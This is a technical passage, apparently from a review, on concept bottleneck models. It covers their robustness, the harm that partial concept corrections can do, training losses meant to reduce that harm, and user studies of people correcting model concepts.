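With every concept corrected, MixCEM reached 90.4% accuracy on noisy bird images, slightly above the ceiling for a predictor given only the true concepts. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it reached 83.7%, compared with a ceiling of 76.4% and 35.5% for the ordinary concept embedding model. MixCEM was therefore still getting useful information from the noisy images. It also responded better to corrections than the other leaky models when the researchers blurred, shrank or rotated the images.

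MixCEM still depends heavily on the overseer. Without corrections, it correctly identified only 11.6% of the birds in noisy images, and on the noisy photographs of CIFAR-10, where software produced the concept labels, it fell short of the minimum standard. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that experts can't correct a concept if the image is too damaged to read. Because the safeguard relies on uncertainty, a confident mistake on an unfamiliar image would let most of the extra information through.

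It isn't clear how the later hybrid models with L_int would do on this test, because Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments did not include noisy images. IntCEM's results suggest that training for corrections helps but isn't enough. It recovered to 78.0% on the noisy birds, but only to 42.1% on the nine-concept animal task. L_int trains f to combine true concepts with the unnamed values of training images, but not with the values that a damaged image produces.

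### Changed backgrounds

Images can also become unfamiliar when their backgrounds change. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, so a model could learn that a forest path means a black-billed cuckoo. In the test images, they reassigned the places, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop.

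| Model | Species error on the original photographs | Species error with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to species sharing concepts. Birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the background was a poor predictor of whether a wing was black, even though it predicted the species perfectly. The CBMs still misclassified about half of the birds, and their concept error rate rose from just over 3% to about 7%.

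These errors were measured without corrections, so the test measures how well the bottleneck resists a misleading background, not how well an overseer can fix the resulting errors. It also suggests another drawback of residual channels. An unnamed unit isn't trained to ignore the coffee shop, and if it learns to recognise places, correcting the bird's wings and beak leaves that information untouched. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested corrections on the same kind of images with 22 concepts. After a full correction on changed backgrounds, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than IntCEM, whose vectors have no fixed part to fall back on.

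A strict bottleneck doesn't guarantee this resistance either. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. One of the nine concepts in the shortened AwA2 list is "plains", a habitat, which a model can easily learn to predict from the scenery.

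## Testing corrections of only some concepts

People rarely correct a whole concept list, even a short one. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), users who were given a list of six concepts changed only 22% of the wrong entries when judging emails and 33% when judging photographs of birds. About a third of the users never changed anything. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), dermatology experts could edit 22 concepts, but changed an average of 2.5 on the images where they made any edits.

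After a partial correction, f receives a mixture of true and predicted concept values, and some of the predictions may still be wrong. In standard training, f receives either all true values or all predicted values.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

A partial correction can do harm even in a model with no leakage. In an invented example, a model decides whether to refer a patient with a mole to a specialist. Concept c₁ is 1 if the mole is growing, and c₂ is 1 if it has a harmless-looking pattern. The model refers the patient when

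2c₁ − 2c₂ + 1 > 0

This rule refers everyone except patients whose mole looks harmless and isn't growing. Suppose doctors want exactly this. One patient has a growing mole with a harmless-looking pattern, so the true values are (1, 1), but g misses both the growth and the pattern and predicts (0, 0).

| What the doctor corrects | Values f receives | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 1 | Refer (right) |
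| Only the pattern | (0, 1) | −1 | Don't refer (wrong) |
| Only the growth | (1, 0) | 3 | Refer (right) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | Refer (right) |

The model was right at first because its two mistakes cancelled out. If a doctor corrects only the pattern, the new value is true, but the patient loses the referral. Neither leakage nor a missing concept can have caused this error, because every value is a hard 0 or 1, the concept list is complete and f applies the correct rule. A test that compares only the uncorrected list with the fully corrected one would not reveal the error.

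Improving one machine-learning model can also make a larger system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Fixes That Fail*, using a system that detects cars and pedestrians.

Correcting only the pattern may still reduce errors on average, even though it fails for this patient. Suppose the four combinations of true values are equally common and g gets each concept wrong 10% of the time, independently. The correction then lowers the share of wrong answers from 9.5% to 5%. It fixes the answer for 4.75% of patients and turns a right answer wrong for 0.25%, or one in 400.

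The average error rate can also rise if the mistakes occur together. If g always gets both concepts wrong or both right, correcting only the pattern raises the error rate whenever growing moles with a harmless-looking pattern outnumber growing moles without one.

One remedy is to update related concepts automatically. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a small module that revises the other concept values after each correction, and reports large gains in accuracy for the same number of corrections. In the mole example, such a module could learn that g tends to miss both signs together, and raise the value for growth when the doctor corrects the pattern. But these automatic updates can be wrong, and Park gave this as the explanation for the stochastic CBM's early drops in accuracy.

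### Defining intervention harm

Verghese and colleagues define harm as an average over cases. Let S be the set of concepts that the oracle corrects, and let R_S be the model's expected task loss after those corrections. The unnamed units, if the model has any, keep their values. The intervention harm of S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the expected loss with no corrections. Correcting S is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. Endpoint harm is η(S) when S contains every concept on the list, and partial harm is η(S) when S leaves some out.

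In the mole example, if we count each wrong answer as a loss of 1, correcting the pattern when mistakes are independent has a harm of 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045. The correction is therefore safe by this definition, although it turns one answer in 400 from right to wrong.

### Harm without limit

Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage are that the unnamed units contain what the concept list leaves out (sufficiency) and that each concept's information stays in its own entry (localisation). These conditions don't rule out intervention harm. Verghese and colleagues prove that even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes, there is no upper limit on the harm that correcting a concept can do.

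Their construction has one listed concept C and one unlisted property U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent. The right answer is a number,

Y = C + bU

where b is greater than 1. The encoder predicts C wrongly with probability p. It also passes on one unnamed unit, which records whether U matches the *predicted* value of C: 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. To recover U, f has to read the unit together with the concept entry.

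Suppose b is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for C. Since U is also 0, the unnamed unit records a match. From these two values, f computes that U is 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1.

An overseer now corrects C to 1. The unnamed unit, whose value the overseer can't see, still records a match. Combined with the corrected C, that match now implies that U is 1, so f outputs 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10.

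The same happens each time g gets C wrong. Correction changes the average squared error from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With b at 10 and p at 1%, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. The shortfall in sufficiency depends only on p, and at 1% it is about 0.08 bits out of 1. We can therefore choose p small enough to nearly satisfy sufficiency, then increase b to make the harm as large as we like.

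However, the share of wrong answers is p both before and after the correction. The correction makes the same errors bigger, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy can fall without limit. It also doesn't show that training would produce such a model. If the unnamed unit stored U directly, the model would do just as well before correction and make no errors afterwards. Training with L_int, the task loss when every listed concept has its true value, would favour that simpler arrangement. The construction shows that developers can't certify corrections as safe by checking only the two conditions.

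### Penalising each harmful step

L_int trains the model only on the fully corrected list. Verghese and colleagues propose a requirement for every step along the way: correcting one more concept should never raise the expected loss. For every set S and every concept i outside it,

R_{S∪{i}} − R_S ≤ 0

An overseer can make any set of corrections one concept at a time, and the harm of the set is the sum of the changes in expected loss at each step. If no step raises the expected loss, no set of corrections is harmful.

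To turn this requirement into a training loss, let ℓ_S be the model's loss on one training example after the corrections in S. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = the average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)

A step that raises the loss incurs a penalty equal to the increase, and any other step incurs none. With 50 concepts there are about 28 quadrillion possible steps, so the program samples five at random for each batch of training examples. It first draws the number of concepts already corrected, with every number equally likely, so that it samples early and late steps equally often. The program adds L_mono, multiplied by its own weight, to the training objective, which already includes L_int.

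Verghese and colleagues let the penalty L_mono change only f and the unnamed units. If it also changed the concept predictions directly, g could reduce the penalty by making its concept values less accurate.

L_mono is stricter than the requirement it comes from, which concerns the average loss. L_mono penalises a rise in loss on any single example, even if the step helps most others. In the mole example, it would penalise the rise for the one patient in 400 even though the correction halves the error rate. The model can also avoid the penalty by ignoring the concepts, because corrections then leave its loss unchanged.

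### What the experiments found

Verghese and colleagues first used artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and 15 unlisted ones. With five concepts, there are only 32 possible sets of corrections and 120 possible orders, so the researchers could test every one. They trained 10,500 hybrid models with different weights on the two losses. Without either loss, 84% of the correction paths passed through a harmful state. With L_int, the average endpoint harm was negative, meaning that full correction helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono reduced the maximum partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was worse than L_int at reducing endpoint harm.

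They also varied how much the answer depended on the unlisted concepts. When it depended on them more, endpoint harm was greater and more paths were harmful, but the maximum partial harm was not higher.

For CUB, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 bird attributes. The sets differed in how much they revealed about the species. For each set they trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed units: one with neither loss, one with L_int and one with both. Fifty concepts have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so they tested 512 random correction orders, using the same orders for all three models.

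L_int brought the mean endpoint harm down from 0.0198 to −0.0019. Yet 91.2% of the paths still passed through a harmful state.

| | With L_int | With L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Mean maximum partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy without corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of concept predictions | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

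The models with neither loss predicted concepts most accurately, with an error of 0.1410. L_int therefore made full corrections safer but made the displayed concept list slightly less accurate.

### How large the harm is

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. Verghese and colleagues count a path as harmful if the average loss at any of its 49 partial corrections exceeds the starting value by more than 0.00000001. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the amount of harm from the 91.2%. A test on 2,374 photographs can't distinguish a rise that small from chance.

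The maximum harm is more informative, but also small. In a later reproduction of the experiment, the loss before correction was about 0.74, which corresponds to a typical probability of 48% for the right species. The maximum harm, a rise in loss of 0.0054, lowers that probability to about 47.5%. Entering all 50 true values has an even smaller benefit, reducing the loss by only 0.0019, or about 0.25% of its starting value. The concept list has little influence on the answer in these models.

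The unnamed units probably explain much of this. A simple classifier given the true values of all 50 concepts still had 60% to 86% of its original uncertainty about the species, so a model that reaches 78% accuracy must get most of its information elsewhere. The "true" values in this test are crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs, so some of the measured harm may come from wrong labels.

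At each step of a random order, the program corrects the same concepts in every photograph, including many that were already right. A human overseer would choose different concepts for different birds and concentrate on entries that looked wrong. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this difference. It could make harm more or less common, and the experiment can't show which. The 512 orders also cover at most about 25,000 of the possible subsets, so an untested subset may do more harm than any tested.

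Finally, an average doesn't show how harm is distributed among cases. A rise of 0.0054 could mean that the model became very slightly less certain about every photograph, with no change in any answer. A possibility that matters far more to an overseer is that the probability of the right species fell from 90% to about 10% for one photograph in 400 and stayed the same for the rest.

### Less harm and less help

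*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CUB experiment with 80 newly drawn concept sets. L_mono again reduced the share of harmful paths, by 39.5 percentage points. But the paper also compared the models' losses, which Verghese and colleagues had not reported. The models with L_mono had a higher loss in all 80 sets, whether the oracle corrected none, some or all of the concepts.

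Harm can fall while the loss rises because harm measures the change from a model's own starting point. For two models and the same corrections,

difference in harm = difference in loss after correction − difference in loss before correction

In the reproduction, L_mono changed the maximum partial harm by

0.0069 − 0.0111 = −0.0042

The models with L_mono were worse after these corrections than the models without it. The corrections appeared to harm them less only because they had started even further behind. When Lai and colleagues adjusted each model's overall confidence on held-out photographs, the difference after correction disappeared, but the models with L_mono were still worse before correction.

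Lai and colleagues then fixed the uncorrected predictions and trained only f's response to corrections, to remove the effect of the starting point. For corrections of a single concept, the version with L_mono kept 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain, so the penalty had made the model respond less to harmful and helpful corrections alike. They got much the same result without L_mono by multiplying the effect of every correction in the models trained with L_int alone by a small number, typically 0.13. This matched the maximum partial harm of the models with L_mono, at a lower loss.

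The losses differ by only about 0.005 to 0.011, and accuracy before correction hardly changed, so L_mono did not ruin these models. Weaker versions of the penalty also raise the loss less. With a weight of 3 instead of 100, L_mono achieved 28% of the reduction in harm without measurably raising the loss after partial corrections. But the results undermine the use of low harm as evidence of good control, because harm can also be low when corrections barely affect the answer.

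A more direct approach is to train the model with the ordinary task loss to answer correctly after random partial corrections. Lai and colleagues found that this lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 but did not reduce the maximum harm. An overseer who cares about the final answer should prefer this model, even though L_mono would look better if only harm were compared.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

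Per-case reporting records whether each answer was right before and after each correction. Shi and colleagues reported results this way for the multimodal CBM, and Lai and colleagues did so for corrections of only some concepts. Lai and colleagues tested models that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant, using six concepts that radiologists record, including the tumour's shape and margin.

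They trained one version to minimise the average loss over the possible corrections and another to minimise the worst loss. They then chose between the versions on held-out cases, either by the least harm or by the lowest loss after correction. Both versions started from the same uncorrected predictions, and the oracle corrected two concepts per case. On images from one hospital, the results for models with a linear f, as shares of all cases, were:

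| Rule for choosing the model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 1.59% | 0.50% | 92.29% |
| Lowest loss after correction | 3.18% | 0.67% | 93.72% |

Choosing by harm avoided a few broken answers but lost half of the repairs. The hospital's data contained only 199 groups of images, so the difference in repairs was about three cases in a typical run. Choosing by harm also produced fewer repairs on two public datasets. However, the models predicted concepts poorly, and better predictions might change this trade-off. On the larger public dataset, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every concept.

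Individual cases can also show which corrections may be harmful. For one benign tumour, correcting the shape or the margin improved the prediction, but correcting the entry for calcifications made it worse. An average over all sets of corrections would hide this difference.

### The test to request

Anyone evaluating a CBM should ask for results on every set of corrections that an overseer is likely to make, as well as on the full correction. This is often practical, because testing a correction on a strict CBM or a hybrid model only requires running f again. With 50 concepts, there are 20,875 ways to correct one, two or three of them. Testing them all on the 2,374 test photographs requires about 50 million runs of f, which takes little compute when f is a single linear layer. With six concepts, developers can test all 62 partial corrections, as Lai and colleagues did.

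Which sets of concepts are likely to be corrected depends on how people will use the model. If people choose freely, the test should concentrate on concept predictions that are wrong and that a person could check in the image. Skirzyński and colleagues limit the number of corrections per case but let the chosen concepts vary between cases, which is closer to human use than a fixed order. If software tells the overseer what to check next, developers should test the sequences it produces. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a system that chooses each question based on the answers so far and the cost of asking about each concept.

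For each set, the developers should report accuracy before and after correction, along with how many wrong answers were repaired and how many right answers were broken. They should also retest the worst sets on new cases, because the worst of 20,000 results will partly reflect bad luck. A set of true corrections that breaks more answers than it repairs is a clear failure. Where one kind of mistake is especially harmful, such as a missed referral, even a few broken answers may be too many.

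Designers can also use the results to improve the interface. If correcting a mole's pattern without checking its growth is risky, the software can prompt the doctor to check both before it updates the answer.

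## Testing with people instead of simulated corrections

Bogani and colleagues ran two online studies with 705 participants to test how well ordinary people find and fix wrong concepts, and whether doing so helps them. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one study, and photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, in the other. Each person judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly and two incorrectly.

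Both models used six concepts, three pointing to each answer. For example, urging haste pointed to an email being fraudulent, and inviting a reply pointed to it being legitimate. Bogani and colleagues assigned people to one of four levels of support: none, the model's answer only, the answer with a fixed list of concepts, or the answer with a list they could edit. Clicking a concept in the editable list switched it on or off, and the model recomputed its answer. People then gave their own answer, which could differ from the model's, and never learned whether it was right.

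| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone (set by the design) | 80% | 80% |

In the email study, all three kinds of support gave significantly better results than no support. In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Editable concepts did not do significantly better than fixed concepts or the model's answer alone in either study.

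In the bird study, people fell far short of an oracle. Given the true values of all six concepts, f classified all 59 sparrows in the test set correctly, so an oracle would have raised the model's accuracy from 80% to about 100%. People who could correct the same six concepts and had the final say over the answer reached 83%.

Even an oracle could hardly have helped on the test emails, because the model's own predictions already gave 92.3% accuracy and true concepts gave only 93%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to identify. Two of them labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the bird values but only 74% of the email values. That difference may well matter, but the lack of room for improvement could by itself explain the disappointing email results.

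### Whether people caught the model's errors

The two wrong predictions in each set of ten matter most for oversight. On birds, people with editable concepts got 60% of these items right. The published averages imply roughly 70% for people who had no support and never saw the model's answers, 55% for those given the model's answer, and 50% for those given fixed concepts, which is no better than guessing. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they point towards over-reliance, which overseers should be aware of under Article 14 of the AI Act.

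Concepts did better in the email study. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. This difference was significant, and the people who saw concepts were about as accurate as the unaided group. Reading the concept list can therefore help people reject a wrong answer even if they can't edit the concepts.

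However, the model was wrong on a larger share of emails in the studies than it normally is. People with fixed concepts caught two thirds of its errors, but the published figures imply that they were right on only about 87% of the emails it classified correctly. If those rates held for a model that is right 92.3% of the time, people would score about 85% overall, which is worse than the model alone, because they would overrule too many of its right answers. This is only a rough estimate, since the researchers deliberately included difficult emails and people might defer more to a more accurate model.

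### How often people fixed wrong concepts

People with editable lists changed 22% of the wrong concept values on emails and 33% on birds. They also changed 9% of the right values on emails and 5% on birds. In this group, 31 of the 87 people on emails and 30 of the 86 on birds never edited anything. The others changed roughly a third of the wrong email values and half of the wrong bird values.

Some edits were tests rather than corrections, because the instructions also invited people to switch concepts on and off to see whether the model's answer would change, and to use this to decide how much to trust the model. The 9% of correct concept values for emails that people changed probably include some of these tests, as well as disagreements about whether an email has an "operational tone".

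The concept names shown on screen may also have caused problems. Bogani and colleagues reworded some concepts to make them easier to understand, but a few of the new names describe something else. The concept that the encoder had learned as "brown crown" appeared as "crested head", defined as a tuft or raised group of feathers. A concept for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, became the colour of the eyebrow. If someone saw no crest and switched "crested head" off, f received the input for a bird without a brown crown, even if the bird had one.

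The email study also withheld information that a real overseer would have. Bogani and colleagues removed the sender's address because a suspicious address can reveal that an email is fraudulent without any help from the concepts. Removing it makes the effect of the concept list easier to measure. But one of the main reasons to have a human overseer is that they may know something that isn't on the list, and a CBM has no input for it.

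### What the researchers randomised and what people chose

Random assignment makes the comparison between the four groups fair, but it doesn't do so for comparisons between people who edited and people who didn't, or between items with edits and items without.

On birds, people were right on 88% of the items where they edited at least one concept and 79% of the items where they edited none. On emails, the figures were 82% with edits and 83% without. The bird difference is statistically significant, but people chose which items to edit. They may have edited the photographs they had looked at most carefully, or those with the clearest markings, which they would have been more likely to get right anyway.

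When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited a concept, accuracy in the bird group that could edit rose to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, but not significantly higher than the accuracy of people shown fixed concepts. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who edit may be more motivated, but they doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails.

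Their supplementary tables make that defence look weaker. On emails, the odds of a right answer with editable concepts were 1.65 times the odds with no support before the exclusion, and 2.04 times afterwards. On birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. So people who edited were more accurate in both studies, even though in one of them answers were no more accurate on items with edits than on items without. We would expect this if people who edited were generally more careful.

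The random assignment in the bird study was also imperfect. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed these checks were in the unaided group. To even out the groups, they assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. They got the same results using only the first 400 recruits, but the uneven exclusions are harder to correct for. If the checks removed the least careful people, the remaining unaided group was unusually careful, and the study may understate how much the model helped.

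An exploratory analysis of the bird study examined how wrong concepts affect trust, using only photographs that the model had classified correctly. When people couldn't edit the concepts, each additional wrong concept on the screen lowered their odds of giving the right answer by 28%. The odds didn't fall when people could edit the concepts. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from zero, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study. It is plausible because people who can't correct a mistake in the list can respond to it only by distrusting the answer.

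### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby and colleagues had already tested CBMs with people, including specialists. In their expert study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. All 12 could edit its concepts, and half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image led to each concept prediction.

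Seven of the experts made 93 edits across 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Only 14 edits changed the model's answer. The edits mostly improved the concept list or left it about as accurate as before, but they did not generally make the model's diagnosis more accurate. Experts who edited were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, too small a difference to be meaningful with 12 people.

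Furby and colleagues see a benefit in how much the experts trusted the model. On images where the experts made no edits, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, more than its accuracy justified. On images where they made edits, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy. But the experts may have made edits because they already disagreed with the model. A suitable rate of agreement also doesn't show that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, since someone could accept 70% of the model's answers, including all the wrong ones.

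The larger study used Blackjack, a card game in which the value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card determine the best move. Furby and colleagues divided 104 people into eight groups of 13. Half of the groups used a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and the others used one that was right 81.3% of the time because it had learned from cards in a different style. This table shows how often people made the best move, leaving out the groups with heat maps:

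| What people saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, people who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, people who didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Showing people fixed concepts significantly improved their moves, but people who edited the concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. The edits reduced the accuracy of the accurate model, which was already right 98.9% of the time and so had very few mistakes to correct. They maintained or raised the inaccurate model's accuracy.

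On moves where people edited the concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its first suggestion to 83.3% for its last. Furby and colleagues warn that this can become over-trust, since with the accurate model the extra agreement did not improve people's play. Agreement can rise simply because a person changes the concepts until the model suggests the move they already had in mind, whether or not that move is good.

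Bogani and colleagues criticise the design of both studies. Thirteen people per group is too few, Blackjack is not a typical use of a CBM, and people had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, which made values in between hard to interpret. The Blackjack study had no unaided group. Each person played one game without the model, but it was always the first, so any later improvement could have come from practice. The expert study had no unaided group, and no group given fixed concepts or only the model's answer, so it can show how specialists use the controls but not whether the controls helped them.

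### When the person is unsure

Real overseers often can't tell whether a concept is present. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when overseers enter a probability instead of a firm yes or no. They asked 89 people to describe two CUB photographs each. For each of the 28 groups of concepts, such as bill shape, participants dragged bars to show how likely each option was. The researchers then fed the resulting 4,984 sets of answers into trained models. Participants never saw a model's prediction, so the study measures how human descriptions affect a model, not whether people can spot its mistakes.

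Most people gave reasonably accurate probabilities, although a few gave very poor ones. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Some of this may be laziness, since giving one plausible colour 100% is quicker than dividing the percentage among three. Collins and colleagues judged accuracy against the majority labels for each species, so some apparent mistakes may describe the individual bird better than those labels do.

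The models performed poorly with these answers. Even when a program picked the concepts most likely to help, some human answers corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong. The test was hard because Collins and colleagues deliberately included many photographs that their models usually got wrong, but an overseer would be most useful on difficult photographs.

The trouble arises partly because an intervention replaces the model's estimate instead of combining it with the person's. Suppose a bird has a dagger-shaped bill and g gives this a probability of 0.9. A person who can see only part of the bill, and is 70% sure, enters 0.7. The person was right to think a dagger shape was more likely than not, yet f now receives weaker evidence for the truth. If the person and g had relied on different evidence, properly combining their estimates would usually give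 a probability above 0.9.

The original CUB crowdworkers could mark a label as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for "probably". Their choice sometimes changed the models' accuracy a great deal. It also wasn't clear what a person was unsure about. Someone who marks a bill as "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded and unsure only whether it is pointed. Spreading their doubt over every possible shape made the corrections much less useful.

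In experiments with simulated uncertainty on chest x-rays and sums of handwritten digits, models trained on firm concept labels lost much of the benefit of corrections when the corrections became uncertain. Models trained on labels that expressed some uncertainty lost less, though too much uncertainty in training made the results worse again. With the real human answers, training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

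### When the edit is wrong

The function f uses whatever value a person enters, even if it is wrong. If its output changes a lot when someone correctly sets "black wing" to 1, it will usually change just as much when someone does so by mistake.

How much this matters depends on how many of the values were wrong to begin with. Let m be the share of concept values that the model gets wrong, u the share of wrong values that people change, and v the share of right values that they change. For yes-or-no concepts,

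share wrong after editing = m(1 − u) + (1 − m)v

Editing improves the list only if m is greater than v / (u + v). With the rates that Bogani and colleagues measured, this threshold is about 29% for emails and 13% for birds. The next table applies these rates to the models' concept errors on their test sets. Its last row shows the hypothetical result if people edited Koh and colleagues' 112-concept bird model at the same rates as the sparrow list.

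| Concept list | Wrong before editing | Wrong after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, six concepts | 10% | 16% |
| Sparrows, six concepts | 39% | 29% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 3.4% | 7% |

These are only illustrations, because the items in the user studies were not a random sample of the test sets, users made some edits only to experiment, and people making important decisions would probably take more care. But the calculation shows why an accurate concept encoder is hard to improve by hand. When nearly all the values are right, even a small rate of mistaken edits adds up.

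Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, measured how models respond when a program enters either true concept values or deliberately false ones. They used CUB, AwA2 and a set of celebrity faces to compare a standard CBM, a concept embedding model and a CBM with an extra training penalty. The penalty encourages the image network's internal filters to form separate groups, each meant to support one concept.

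On CUB, the model with the penalty gained almost as much from true values as the standard CBM, while the concept embedding model gained less. When every value was false, the model with the penalty lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues think less information bypasses the concepts with the penalty, so the answer depends more on what people enter. They trained each model only once and don't claim to have shown the cause.

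A large drop in accuracy after an overseer enters false concept values shows that the concepts affect the model's answer, but also that a careless overseer can do a lot of damage. A small drop could mean that the model has some protection against mistakes, or that it mostly ignores the concepts. Testing true values as well helps to tell these two explanations apart, because a model that ignores the concepts will barely improve with true values either.

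### Learning when to ask

One way to reduce mistaken edits is to ask for a person's help only where that person is likely to do better than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a CBM that does this. Each concept predictor and the label predictor f have an extra output that means "ask the person". When this output scores highest, the model uses the person's answer for that concept or for the final class. Otherwise it uses its own prediction.

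The ideal training loss counts mistakes, whoever makes them, and adds a fixed charge λ for each question. If the model answers, the expected cost is the probability that it is wrong. If the person answers, the cost is λ plus the probability that the person is wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

P(model wrong) − P(person wrong) > λ

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's belly. The model should defer to someone who is wrong about such bellies 10% of the time, but not to someone who is wrong 25% of the time. It learns when to defer by training on examples that include both the person's answers and the true ones, without ever being given these probabilities.

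A loss that counts mistakes directly is impractical to train with, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother one. They prove that minimising the smoother loss also minimises the original, provided that the concept predictors and f are trained independently and share no adjustable parameters. The proof therefore doesn't cover joint training, which many CBMs use.

The clearest gains came from CIFAR-10H, which adds real people's class labels to photographs from CIFAR-10. The 16 concepts in this test were not enough to identify every class; they can't separate deer from cats, for instance. With no charge for asking, accuracy depended on which questions the program could put to a person:

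| What the program could ask about | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Class only | 91.9% |
| Both | 98.4% |

The model that could ask about both still chose the class itself for about 82% of the photographs. When λ rose to 0.5, it stopped getting useful help and its accuracy fell to 82.9%, the same as an ordinary CBM. However, people supplied only the class labels. The model received the true concept values, so part of the gain again came from an oracle.

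On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers about concepts, using the uncertainty that the original crowdworkers had recorded. With these answers, asking about concepts was no better than asking only about the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. When the penalty for asking was very low, the program referred almost every bird to a simulated person who always knew the species, and accuracy was close to 100%. That figure doesn't measure the effect of concept corrections, because the simulated person identified the species of almost every bird.

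One case shows how the method could help an overseer. For a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the program queried five of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its bill wasn't clearly cone-shaped and its back was hardly visible. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but they corrected the predicted species. Entering all 112 true values would have made the model more confident in that species.

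Asking a person five questions is much more realistic than asking 112, and the program picks the five by comparing the model with that particular person, which a simple uncertainty score can't do. But nobody has shown that people answer such questions well when they appear on a screen next to the model's prediction. The method also needs a record of each expert's past answers, and assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If a new scanner makes the model confidently wrong about bone spurs, the program may never ask about them, and an overseer who has come to rely on its questions may not check for them either.

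### A study that would test oversight

Bogani and colleagues' four groups are the right starting point for a better study. A fifth group would mark the concepts they disagree with, but the model would not recompute its answer. This would help separate the effect of editing concepts from the effect of looking at them closely.

| Group | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No support | Whether seeing the model's answer makes people worse at the cases it gets wrong |
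| Model's answer only | What the concept list adds |
| Answer and fixed concepts | What being able to respond to the list adds |
| Concepts that people can mark as wrong | What comes from checking each concept |
| Editable concepts | What comes from the model's new answer |

The main result should be how often people reach the right answer when the model is wrong. The study should also report how often people overrule the model when it is right, and compare the accuracy of people and model together with that of the model alone. If together they are no more accurate than the model alone, the controls may still be useful for accountability.

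To measure whether people find wrong concepts, researchers should insert some of the errors themselves. They could show half of the participants an x-ray with a correct concept list, and the other half the same x-ray with one false entry in the list. Some false entries should change the model's answer and others should not, because people may check the list only when the answer looks odd. Comparing the two groups would show how a concept error affects people's decisions, whether or not they notice it. The participants should be people who would do the job in practice, and the concept names they see should mean the same as in the training data.

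Such a study needs enough model errors to detect an effect. With about 86 people per group and two errors each, Bogani and colleagues had about 172 answers per group on items the model got wrong. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 65%, a study would need roughly 370 such answers per group, and more in practice because answers from the same person are related.

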